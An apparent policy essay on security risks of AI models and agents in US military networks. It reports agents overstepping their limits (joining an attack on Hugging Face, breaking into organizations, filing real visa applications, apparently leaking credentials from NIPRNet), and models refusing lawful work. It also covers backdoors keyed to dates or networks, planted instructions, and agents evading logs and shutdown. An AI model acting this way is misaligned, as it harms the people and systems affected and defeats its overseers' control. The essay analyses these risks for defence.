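Teaching officers to distrust AI would be dangerous too. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under stress.

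*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that the main risk of military AI comes from how people use it, not from the technology itself. Sycophancy makes the two hard to separate. An officer who trusts a model too much is more dangerous when its answers also match his views, because his errors and the model's both go uncorrected.

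### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

One official claim about a chatbot in combat comes from a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, then the head of the Pentagon's AI office. The government attached the statement on 15 June 2026 when it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres near Memphis. In that lawsuit the NAACP, a civil rights organization, argues that xAI installed 27 turbines without the permits it needed.

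According to the Justice Department's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Grok, working through Maven, enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. Stanley is less specific in his own statement, quoted in Gungor (2026), *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*. He credits "MSS (Maven Smart Systems) frontier workflows" and then calls the result a testament to the efficiency that the government version of Grok made possible.

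The difference matters because Maven did not rely on Grok alone. Gungor also relays a Washington Post report from March that the Pentagon had used Claude and Maven to plan attacks on Iran. xAI had reached its agreement on classified use only in late February. Grok may have contributed a lot or very little. According to Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in combat, though he listed targeting among the missions it supports.

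Stanley made the statement under oath, so the count of targets is probably right. But the statement was meant to help keep xAI's power supply running, and the government argued that the court had no role in reviewing its reasons for seeking dismissal. If the judge agreed, nobody in court would need to test the claim about Grok. The passages quoted in the motion and in news reports include no error rate.

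Maven had a good record before 2026. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a team of 20 and performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. Speed can also matter a great deal in war, for example when a missile launcher will move within the hour. But the corps' results came from a system that included image recognition and other software, so they don't show what a chatbot adds.

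Stanley's figures also give the scale of the targeting without an accuracy rate. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is an average of about one every three minutes. That isn't the time officers spent on each target, since many could work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. The figures would be the same whether 1 per cent of the targets were wrong, which would mean 20 mistaken strikes, or 5 per cent, which would mean 100.

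The Pentagon could settle part of this without revealing how it chooses targets. If investigators checked 300 randomly chosen strikes against later evidence and found no wrong targets, they could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1 per cent. They could also report how many of the system's suggestions officers had rejected. A very low number could mean that the suggestions were good or that officers had stopped checking them. Commanders could find out which by adding targets they know to be wrong to an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch.

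## Software agents that hold military credentials

An AI agent with software tools and a network account can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's mistake in a brief has no effect until an officer acts on it. The harm an agent's mistake can do depends mainly on its account's permissions.

Suppose an agent is tidying a secret database and wrongly concludes that a new report on the fictional 14th Brigade duplicates an old one. An ordinary error, a backdoor or a hidden instruction in a captured document might have caused the mistake. In each case, the agent's permissions determine what it can do to the reports.

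| What the agent's account can do | Possible result of the mistake | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read reports | A summary leaves out the new report | Someone reads the report itself |
| Edit and delete reports | The report disappears for every user | Staff restore it from a backup |
| Send messages as well | Other headquarters delete their copies | Staff contact every recipient |
| Administer the system | The deletion extends to backups and logs | Perhaps none |

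An agent is more likely to make a mistake on a longer task. If each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, an agent that takes 50 steps has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong (1 − 0.99^50).

Models on classified networks seem to have had few such permissions so far. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn describes Claude there as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It appeared only in tightly controlled places and had no connection to "effectors", a military term for weapons and other equipment that acts on the world. But the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with the four suppliers were for developing agents, so that may change.

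### The contractor's agent on NIPRNet

WIRED reported on 29 October 2026 that a contractor working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude agent to NIPRNet using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, several intelligence agencies use the system involved, which holds controlled unclassified information. WIRED's unnamed sources said the contractor gave the agent a login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the security controls of the normal login process. It ran for about two months before anyone identified it. WIRED said only that the incident happened earlier in 2026, so it may have begun before or after the Pentagon told its staff to stop using Claude.

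The agent needed internet access to do its work, and it appears to have sent the contractor's login details, other passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. IBTimes UK reports that NIST had flagged this website as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers give instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

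Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. It did not say who investigated, or whether it denies that the connection and the data transfer happened. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks. WIRED reported no indication that hackers had got into a classified system. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of login details "confirmed", but WIRED wrote only that the agent appears to have sent them.

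WIRED's sources also said Accenture did not initially report the incident to the government. Defence contractors must report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it is not publicly known whether that rule applied here.

If the sources are right, the agent could have done serious damage without any hostile instruction. Anyone who obtained the passwords might have been able to log in as the contractor, and the map would have shown which systems to try next. The system's records would also have listed the agent's actions under the contractor's name, making it hard to tell which of them had written a particular piece of code.

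### Code that moves to a secret network

Who wrote that code matters because developers often test tools on NIPRNet before administrators move them to SIPRNet or JWICS. Jake Williams's warning about code that turns malicious only on a classified network applies to this move. A program can check which network it is running on, so tests on NIPRNet could miss the malicious part, much as tests of a poisoned model can miss a backdoor.

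An attacker might get the agent to write malicious code by planting instructions in a web page that it reads. The agent might also create a security hole by mistake, which a spy with a login on the classified network could later use.

An agent may write code faster than reviewers can check it. An agent that writes 1,000 lines a day would produce 60,000 lines in 60 days, and a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to check them. Besides reviewing code, administrators could run it in an isolated copy of the secret network, with the same computer names and addresses, to see whether its behaviour changes. They could also refuse any code whose author they can't identify, but that only works if agents submit code under their own names.

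### Agents that reached outside systems

The contractor had deliberately connected the agent to the Pentagon system. In other cases in 2026, agents reached outside systems that nobody had authorized them to use. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents in an OpenAI test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during security tests. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) also discusses cases involving Google and Meta.

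TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* describes a milder case, in which agents that Anthropic was testing on a copy of a government form went to the State Department's real website instead. They submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic said its agents may look for another route when they meet an obstacle, especially if their instructions are ambiguous.

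An agent on a classified network would often be denied access to files, because need-to-know rules close most files to most accounts. If it were told to finish an assessment and a permission check blocked a report, it might look for a copy in another command's files or ask a different agent for the contents. The air gap would keep it off the internet, but it could still do a lot of harm inside the network.

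These cases don't show how often a military agent would do this. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many times the agents ran, and some of the tests were designed to measure hacking ability, which most military agents would not need. But the companies involved know their models better than any military operator does, and they still failed to keep the agents within bounds.

### Senator Warner's claim about Mythos

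An agent that is good at finding security flaws may be able to exceed its permissions. Mythos, an Anthropic model that only vetted partners may use, has advanced hacking skills. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

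A US official gave the agency's reporter, Ben Finley, a more limited account. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using the model to secure important software. Mythos had found some vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

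Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take Warner's statement literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats. The same article notes that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example.

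In a letter to the government, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models and were not assessing Warner's claim. If they are right, the test is more worrying, because adversaries may have access to models that could find the same flaws.

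The official's version is safer to rely on because it separates finding a flaw from using it. Warner may know more from classified briefings, but his public statement was a secondhand summary of a conversation. It is also not publicly known whether the testers started Mythos inside the networks or gave it a login. If they did, the test provides little evidence about whether an attacker abroad could cross the air gap. It would provide more evidence about what an agent already inside could do, the situation the Pentagon would create by giving agents accounts there.

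### Identity and permissions

The NSA and its Five Eyes intelligence partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice appears in their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which was modified in September. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most uses of agents on SIPRNet and JWICS, which exist to carry sensitive information. But the guidance also acknowledges that agents increasingly support important work in defence, and most of it explains how to limit the damage they can do.

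Each software agent should have its own account and cryptographic keys. The operator should keep a register of agents and their keys, and refuse any key that isn't on it. If an agent misbehaves, the operator can then cancel its keys without locking out a person or other agents.

Such a register would not by itself have stopped the alleged connection on NIPRNet, because the agent used a human's login and would have looked like that human to the system. The network would also need to detect when software is using a person's account and block traffic to unapproved websites. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends blocking such traffic. It was published on 16 October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, the last of which helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure. Parnes, a co-founder of a security company, argues that these practices leave out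 the identity layer. His company has an interest in the subject, but the NIPRNet case supports his view that identity deserves more attention.

The next safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only its user's. On a classified network, a sensible rule would be never to let an agent do more than its user can, and usually to let it do much less. An agent that summarizes reports for Alice needs to read some of the files she is cleared for and write one new document, but it doesn't need her right to send messages or delete files.

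Permissions can also go out of date. The guidance warns against checking them only when an agent starts, because an attacker could later exploit an approval that should have expired. It also recommends that agents never be able to change their own permissions.

An agent may also trust another agent too readily. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. A military supply agent could fail in the same way.

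All of this assumes that the software enforcing the permissions has no serious flaws. The October practices tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. An operator should therefore keep the most sensitive files on systems the agent can't reach, in case it gets past the permission checks elsewhere.

### Approval of risky actions

A person can approve an agent's actions before it carries them out. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended this in advice about an incident involving an agent. But if people have to approve everything, they will probably stop looking closely. Suppose an agent asks for approval 500 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The officer in charge would get a harmful request every two days on average, and automation bias makes it likely that they would approve it along with the rest.

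It would be better for the agent to ask an officer for approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or affect people outside the agent's own unit, such as deleting a report or sending an order. Ordinary program code should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, a hidden instruction could cause it to classify a dangerous action as routine. The officer should also see the exact action, such as the names of the files the agent is about to delete, and not just the agent's description.

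For actions with moderate stakes, the Five Eyes guidance suggests having several agents approve instead of a person. For high-stakes actions, it calls for a person's approval as well. Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because agents that run on the same model may make nearly all the same mistakes. If two agents each wrongly approve 5 per cent of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.25 per cent. If they run on the same model, that rate could stay close to 5 per cent. Using models from different suppliers would reduce this overlap but not remove it.

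### Logs and a tested shutdown

Investigators need a log of what an agent read, which tools it used and who gave it the task, and the agent must not be able to alter that log. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. Someone outside the IT staff asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to. On a military network, a spy could use such a request to destroy evidence that he doesn't have permission to delete himself.

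Even complete logs can be hard to use. According to the guidance, they can become very large, and it may be difficult to tell which of several agents sharing a task caused an error. The operator therefore needs real-time alerts for unusual actions. The October practices also suggest planting canaries, decoys that no agent should have reason to touch, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the government's current term for advanced AI. On a classified network, a fake report in a closed compartment could serve as a canary, since an agent that opened it would have got past a permission check.

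An alert is only useful if someone can stop the agent quickly. Ten minutes is a fast response for a human team, but an agent that takes ten actions a second could take 6,000 in that time. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) included ways to interrupt or halt agents in its recommended controls. Speed also matters when defending against enemy agents, and Eddy (2026) reports on new guidance for this in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

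Closing an agent's program may not stop all its activity, because the agent may have started other agents, scheduled later tasks or saved a password elsewhere. A shutdown should also cancel the agent's keys and those of any agents it started. The October practices recommend drills, and a useful drill would measure how long it takes before none of these agents can act.

The practices also call for plans to shut agents down if the monitoring system fails or someone tampers with it. Investigators should preserve the model's weights and its working environment, and the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before anyone restarts the agents. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents, though they may also apply to organizations that use agents.

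National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* focuses on agents that exceed their limits without anyone instructing them to. It excludes incidents caused by a hidden instruction or a deliberately planted backdoor, because an adversary directed the agent's actions. That distinction is reasonable for an investigation, but a military operator who sees an agent opening forbidden files won't know at first which kind of incident it is. The shutdown procedure should therefore be the same for both.

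An adversary might also want to trigger a shutdown. If opening a canary file automatically stopped every agent in a headquarters, the adversary could disable them all during a crisis by planting an instruction to open one. The operator could limit this by at first stopping only the affected agent and any agents it had launched, and by making sure staff can work without agents. Under the Five Eyes guidance quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, organizations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. For a headquarters, that would include regular exercises with the agents switched off.

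## Dependence on the supplier: weights, updates and staff

A headquarters can practise working without its AI agents, but it depends on the supplier to build new versions of the model behind them. The supplier also guards the weights before delivery, and contractors and cloud companies then install and run the model. An adversary could recruit someone at any of these firms, and any firm could stop providing its part for its own reasons.

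### From the data centre to the classified cloud

The best public account of how a model reaches military systems comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic hands Claude to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and has no other role in deploying it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone approves it for use. This account rests on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not rebut it. No comparable account of how Grok reaches military systems is publicly known.

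At each stage, different people could steal or alter the model, and different checks apply.

| Stage | Who could steal or alter the model | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Hackers in the supplier's network; its engineers | Few people with access; a second person approves changes | An engineer misusing legitimate access; poisoned data |
| Signing | Anyone who controls the signing key | Special hardware that protects the key | Changes made before signing |
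| Delivery | Staff of the contractor or cloud company | Signature and hash | Changes made before signing |
| Testing | Testers who copy the weights or hide a fault | Cleared staff; a second team | Triggers that nobody tries |
| Transfer to the classified network | Whoever carries the files across | The same hash, computed again on arrival | Changes made before signing |
| Operation | Administrators with valid accounts | Cleared staff, logs and repeated hashes | Changes to files that nobody hashes |

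The supplier's network is probably the easiest place to steal the model's weights, because unlike SIPRNet it connects to the internet. A thief could practise attacks on a private copy without the supplier noticing, though stealing the weights would not give him a route into SIPRNet.

The file's size helps defenders somewhat. Copying one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. If the supplier limits outgoing traffic from its storage to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about 93 days. The limit doesn't stop an employee who can copy the file to a drive and carry it out of the building.

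In a 2024 report, the think tank RAND ranked defences for model weights in five levels, according to the attackers they should stop, and concluded that nobody could yet protect weights against the most determined operations of the leading states. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, but its policy at the time did not require the new standard to withstand state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which showed that a laboratory's internal barriers can also fail without a foreign spy. A military reviewer should therefore plan for the possibility that an adversary already has a copy of the public model's weights.

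### What a matching hash proves

A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a 256-bit number from a file of any size. If someone changes a single weight, the hash changes completely. Finding a different file with the same hash would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. To sign the file, the supplier applies a secret key to the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

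The Pentagon can compare a model file's hash with the one the supplier signed, but this only detects changes made after signing. Suppose an engineer at the supplier secretly retrains a model to play down reports about one country's navy. If he replaces the clean file with the altered one after the supplier has signed it, the hashes won't match and the Pentagon's staff will reject the file. If he replaces it before signing, the supplier will sign the altered file and the hashes will match.

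A buyer can check some ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with the delivered copy. This is hardly possible with a large model. Training it again would be extremely expensive and could produce slightly different weights even from the same data, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A supplier can keep signed records of its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. These would help investigators find out when a change was made, though a dishonest engineer might be able to falsify them.

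Hashes also let the Pentagon confirm that the weights in use on SIPRNet are the ones it tested, because the two files will have the same hash. The unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 didn't alter the weights, though, so a hash of the weights alone would still have matched. An operator should also hash the system prompt, the filters and the software that runs the model, and repeat the check regularly.

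### Microsoft's digital escorts

Cloud companies need people to maintain their servers, and those people can do harm even if every file arrives intact. In July 2025 the non-profit news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Those systems held sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Levels 4 and 5).

The Pentagon requires anyone with access to such data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", who were US citizens with security clearances. An engineer in China would take on a repair job, meet an escort in an online call and send commands for the escort to enter into the Pentagon's system.

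Many escorts couldn't judge what they were entering. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, earning barely more than the minimum wage. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said escorts would not know if a script labelled as a server repair did something malicious. He also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. ProPublica wrote that it was difficult to know whether any of the engineers had carried out an attack.

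Within days of the story, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud, and Hegseth ordered a review. In August 2025 he said the arrangement had ended and announced an outside audit.

Replacing the engineers in China doesn't help if the people supervising the work still can't understand it. Staff who carry a model's weights onto SIPRNet have a similar problem. Their clearance is evidence that they are trustworthy, but it doesn't enable them to spot a backdoor in the weights.

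Senior Pentagon officials also seem to have known little about the arrangement, which had existed for nearly a decade. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, told ProPublica that he probably should have known about it. Before a model goes onto a classified network, a reviewer should ask for a list of everyone who can enter commands on its servers, including subcontractors, and everyone who tells them what to enter.

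### Anthropic's two limits

Security experts worried that a foreign government might use the staff in China. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon claimed that the supplier itself was the danger.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

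In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law had not foreseen the surveillance that AI makes possible.

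Hegseth replied that no supplier could have a veto over the military. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, that would have been a serious weakness in any operation where officers have only minutes to act.

Anthropic's limits on use existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon typed and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the feature couldn't block anything.

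A supplier's agreement to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't change what its model has learned to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Another supplier could accept the clause in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses a lawful request during a battle. Tests on the delivered copy are a better guide to that risk than the contract.

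Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons is useful evidence even to people who disagree with his policy, because a supplier usually knows its model's failures better than a buyer does. A reviewer could ask the suppliers that accepted the clause which tests convinced them their models were reliable enough.

### Whether a supplier can alter an installed model

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo on 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. On 17 March he told the court that such interference was reasonably likely. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to an installed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

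Anthropic said it could not access, alter or shut down an installed model. The weights don't change by themselves, and a new version replaces the old one completely, after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government offered no evidence against this. The claim is also technically plausible, particularly on an air-gapped network, where a command from the company's offices could not reach the server.

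A supplier could still hide a backdoor in the weights before delivery. A model has no clock, but operators often put the date in the system prompt, so the backdoor could be designed to activate on a particular date. Testers could look for this by changing the date in their prompts.

The Pentagon had a stronger argument about future versions of the model, which its lawyers said Anthropic might poison before delivery. Judge Rita Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, and that the government had produced no evidence that those tests would miss a planted fault. Her finding depended on the evidence the two sides had submitted. The backdoor experiments described earlier show that ordinary tests can miss a trigger, so the Pentagon's worry was reasonable.

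But the same worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An insider at xAI had already changed Grok's instructions without approval.

The Pentagon's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic after the company's public criticism. Lin found this hard to reconcile with officials' behavior. In February, Hegseth had threatened to use a law for goods essential to national security to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

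In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026). That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

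### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
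| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Conduct that may limit functions the government needs, even without hostile intent |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep complying with the second designation, since the California ruling doesn't cancel it.

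Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought the law concerned what a supplier does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

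The two courts were considering somewhat different dangers. Lin was mainly concerned with secret sabotage, for which she found no credible basis. The appeals court was also concerned with a model openly refusing to do part of its job, which models certainly do. Two of its judges went further at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability were enough for a designation, the Pentagon would have to designate all its AI suppliers, because their models are unpredictable too.

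A broad reading of the law could also make reviews harder, because companies may keep quiet about their models' limits if admitting them puts contracts at risk. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports Anthropic's related argument that the decision exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018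 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Neither designation was a complete security measure. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government described the limits of the designation Lin later blocked to the California court. A contractor could still have used Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately forbade it. A poisoned model could also put malicious code into that software, so this would have been a strange gap to leave if officials had really expected Anthropic to poison its models.

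### The cost of relying on one model

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting users, systems or tasks. The Pentagon says the move was complete by 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order.

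Staff could keep using Claude during those 220 days while they prepared replacements, because Anthropic couldn't switch off the installed copies. The period would have been far more disruptive if Claude had stopped working on the first day. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help with a changeover. A dangerous flaw in Claude, however, might have forced the Pentagon to shut it down at once, leaving some systems with no approved substitute.

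Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake, even apart from the dispute. He worried that a single supplier might fall behind its competitors. Without new versions, an installed model doesn't get worse, but it keeps every flaw that an adversary discovers.

The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also depended on Anthropic. According to a Financial Times report relayed by TechSpot, the company placed about six engineers inside the agency to guide its use of Mythos and adapt the model to particular tasks. The agency reportedly used Mythos for offensive cyber operations, although it was unclear whether the engineers helped with live ones. The NSA would not confirm or deny these claims.

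Parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 by 23 June amid the supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). It isn't publicly known how much work this interrupted. An unusually capable model that an agency had built its methods around would be harder to replace than an assistant that drafts memos.

Anthropic's statement that it can't reach installed models describes its access from outside. But engineers are also reportedly on site, and one who customizes a model inside an agency may be able to alter it with the agency's permission. These engineers know the model well and can repair faults quickly, but they need the same supervision as any other administrator, from someone who understands their work.

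### Several suppliers and more reviews

The Pentagon is addressing its dependence on Claude by using several models. If one supplier withdraws or suffers a theft, others may be able to take over. The Pentagon also has less reason to accept a supplier's terms, or to overlook the supplier's security failures, when it can switch to another.

But each supplier adds another network to protect, another group of engineers whom a spy could recruit, and more versions to review. Suppose a thorough review takes one team six weeks and each supplier releases a new version every three months. One supplier would require 24 team-weeks of review a year, and four would require 96, enough to keep two teams busy almost all year, not counting urgent repairs. If the Pentagon had only one qualified team, it would have to shorten the reviews or keep using old versions.

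Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month or perhaps every week. Such rapid change is a good argument against depending on one supplier, but an office that always wanted the leading model would never finish a review. For work that can't stop, two thoroughly reviewed models would probably be safer than four reviewed hastily. The operator could also keep the last approved version of each in reserve and install new versions only when they fix a serious flaw or do the job much better.

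A reserve model is of little use in an emergency if nobody has tried it on the actual work. Staff write system prompts and connect tools for a particular model, and another model may give worse answers to the same instructions. A headquarters could test the reserve model by running its usual tasks on it for a day every few months and counting how many the model completes correctly.

Buying models from several companies also leaves other dependencies in place. If all the models run in one company's cloud, a dishonest administrator there might be able to alter them all, and a single failure could stop them all. In Maven, for example, the Pentagon has replaced Claude with models from other suppliers, but they all still reach its analysts through Palantir.

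## The security review before a model is admitted

No model should go into service on a classified network until an official has accepted the remaining risk in writing. This authorization to operate comes near the end of the Risk Management Framework, a procedure that applies to every Pentagon computer system. The framework is older than today's chatbots. It covers servers, accounts and software thoroughly, but is much less specific about the risk that a model will flatter an officer or follow instructions in a captured document.

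### The procedure in order

The system's owner first rates the harm that would follow if its information leaked, someone altered it, or it became unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high. A chatbot on SIPRNet will almost certainly rate high for leaks. A misleading summary can do a commander as much harm as a leak, though the owner might rate alteration lower because the model only drafts text.

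The ratings determine which safeguards, or controls, the system needs. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 lists more than 1,000 controls. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the committee that sets rules for national security systems, specifies which controls go with each rating. For example, SI-7 calls for checks that nobody has altered the software, and SI-4 calls for monitoring. The owner can adjust the list to suit the system but must record every deviation.

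The cloud needs its own approval. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants only a provisional authorization for an Impact Level, and the office that wants to use the cloud builds its own authorization on it. At IL6, the approval covers matters such as staff clearances, encryption and the connection to SIPRNet, but it doesn't test the model. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that ChatGPT and Grok have IL5 accreditation, which likewise covers the protection of information, not the accuracy of the answers.

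An assessor who didn't build the system then checks that the controls work. The model goes through a simpler review, called Assess Only. In its guide to applying the framework to AI, DoD (2025) says that "AI models do not need an ATO" (authorization to operate), but the servers that host them do. The team documents the model's source, training background, scan results and security tests, and adds this record to the servers' file. If a scan finds a serious flaw in the servers, staff fix the flaw and retest the model in case the repair has affected it.

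The authorizing official reads the combined file and can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions and a plan for fixing the remaining problems. Approvals have traditionally lasted up to three years, but suppliers release new versions of the software every few months. According to the guide, these officials should consider performance figures but "are not responsible for model performance". Officials who accept the risk of a break-in therefore don't have to answer for model errors such as a wrongly chosen target.

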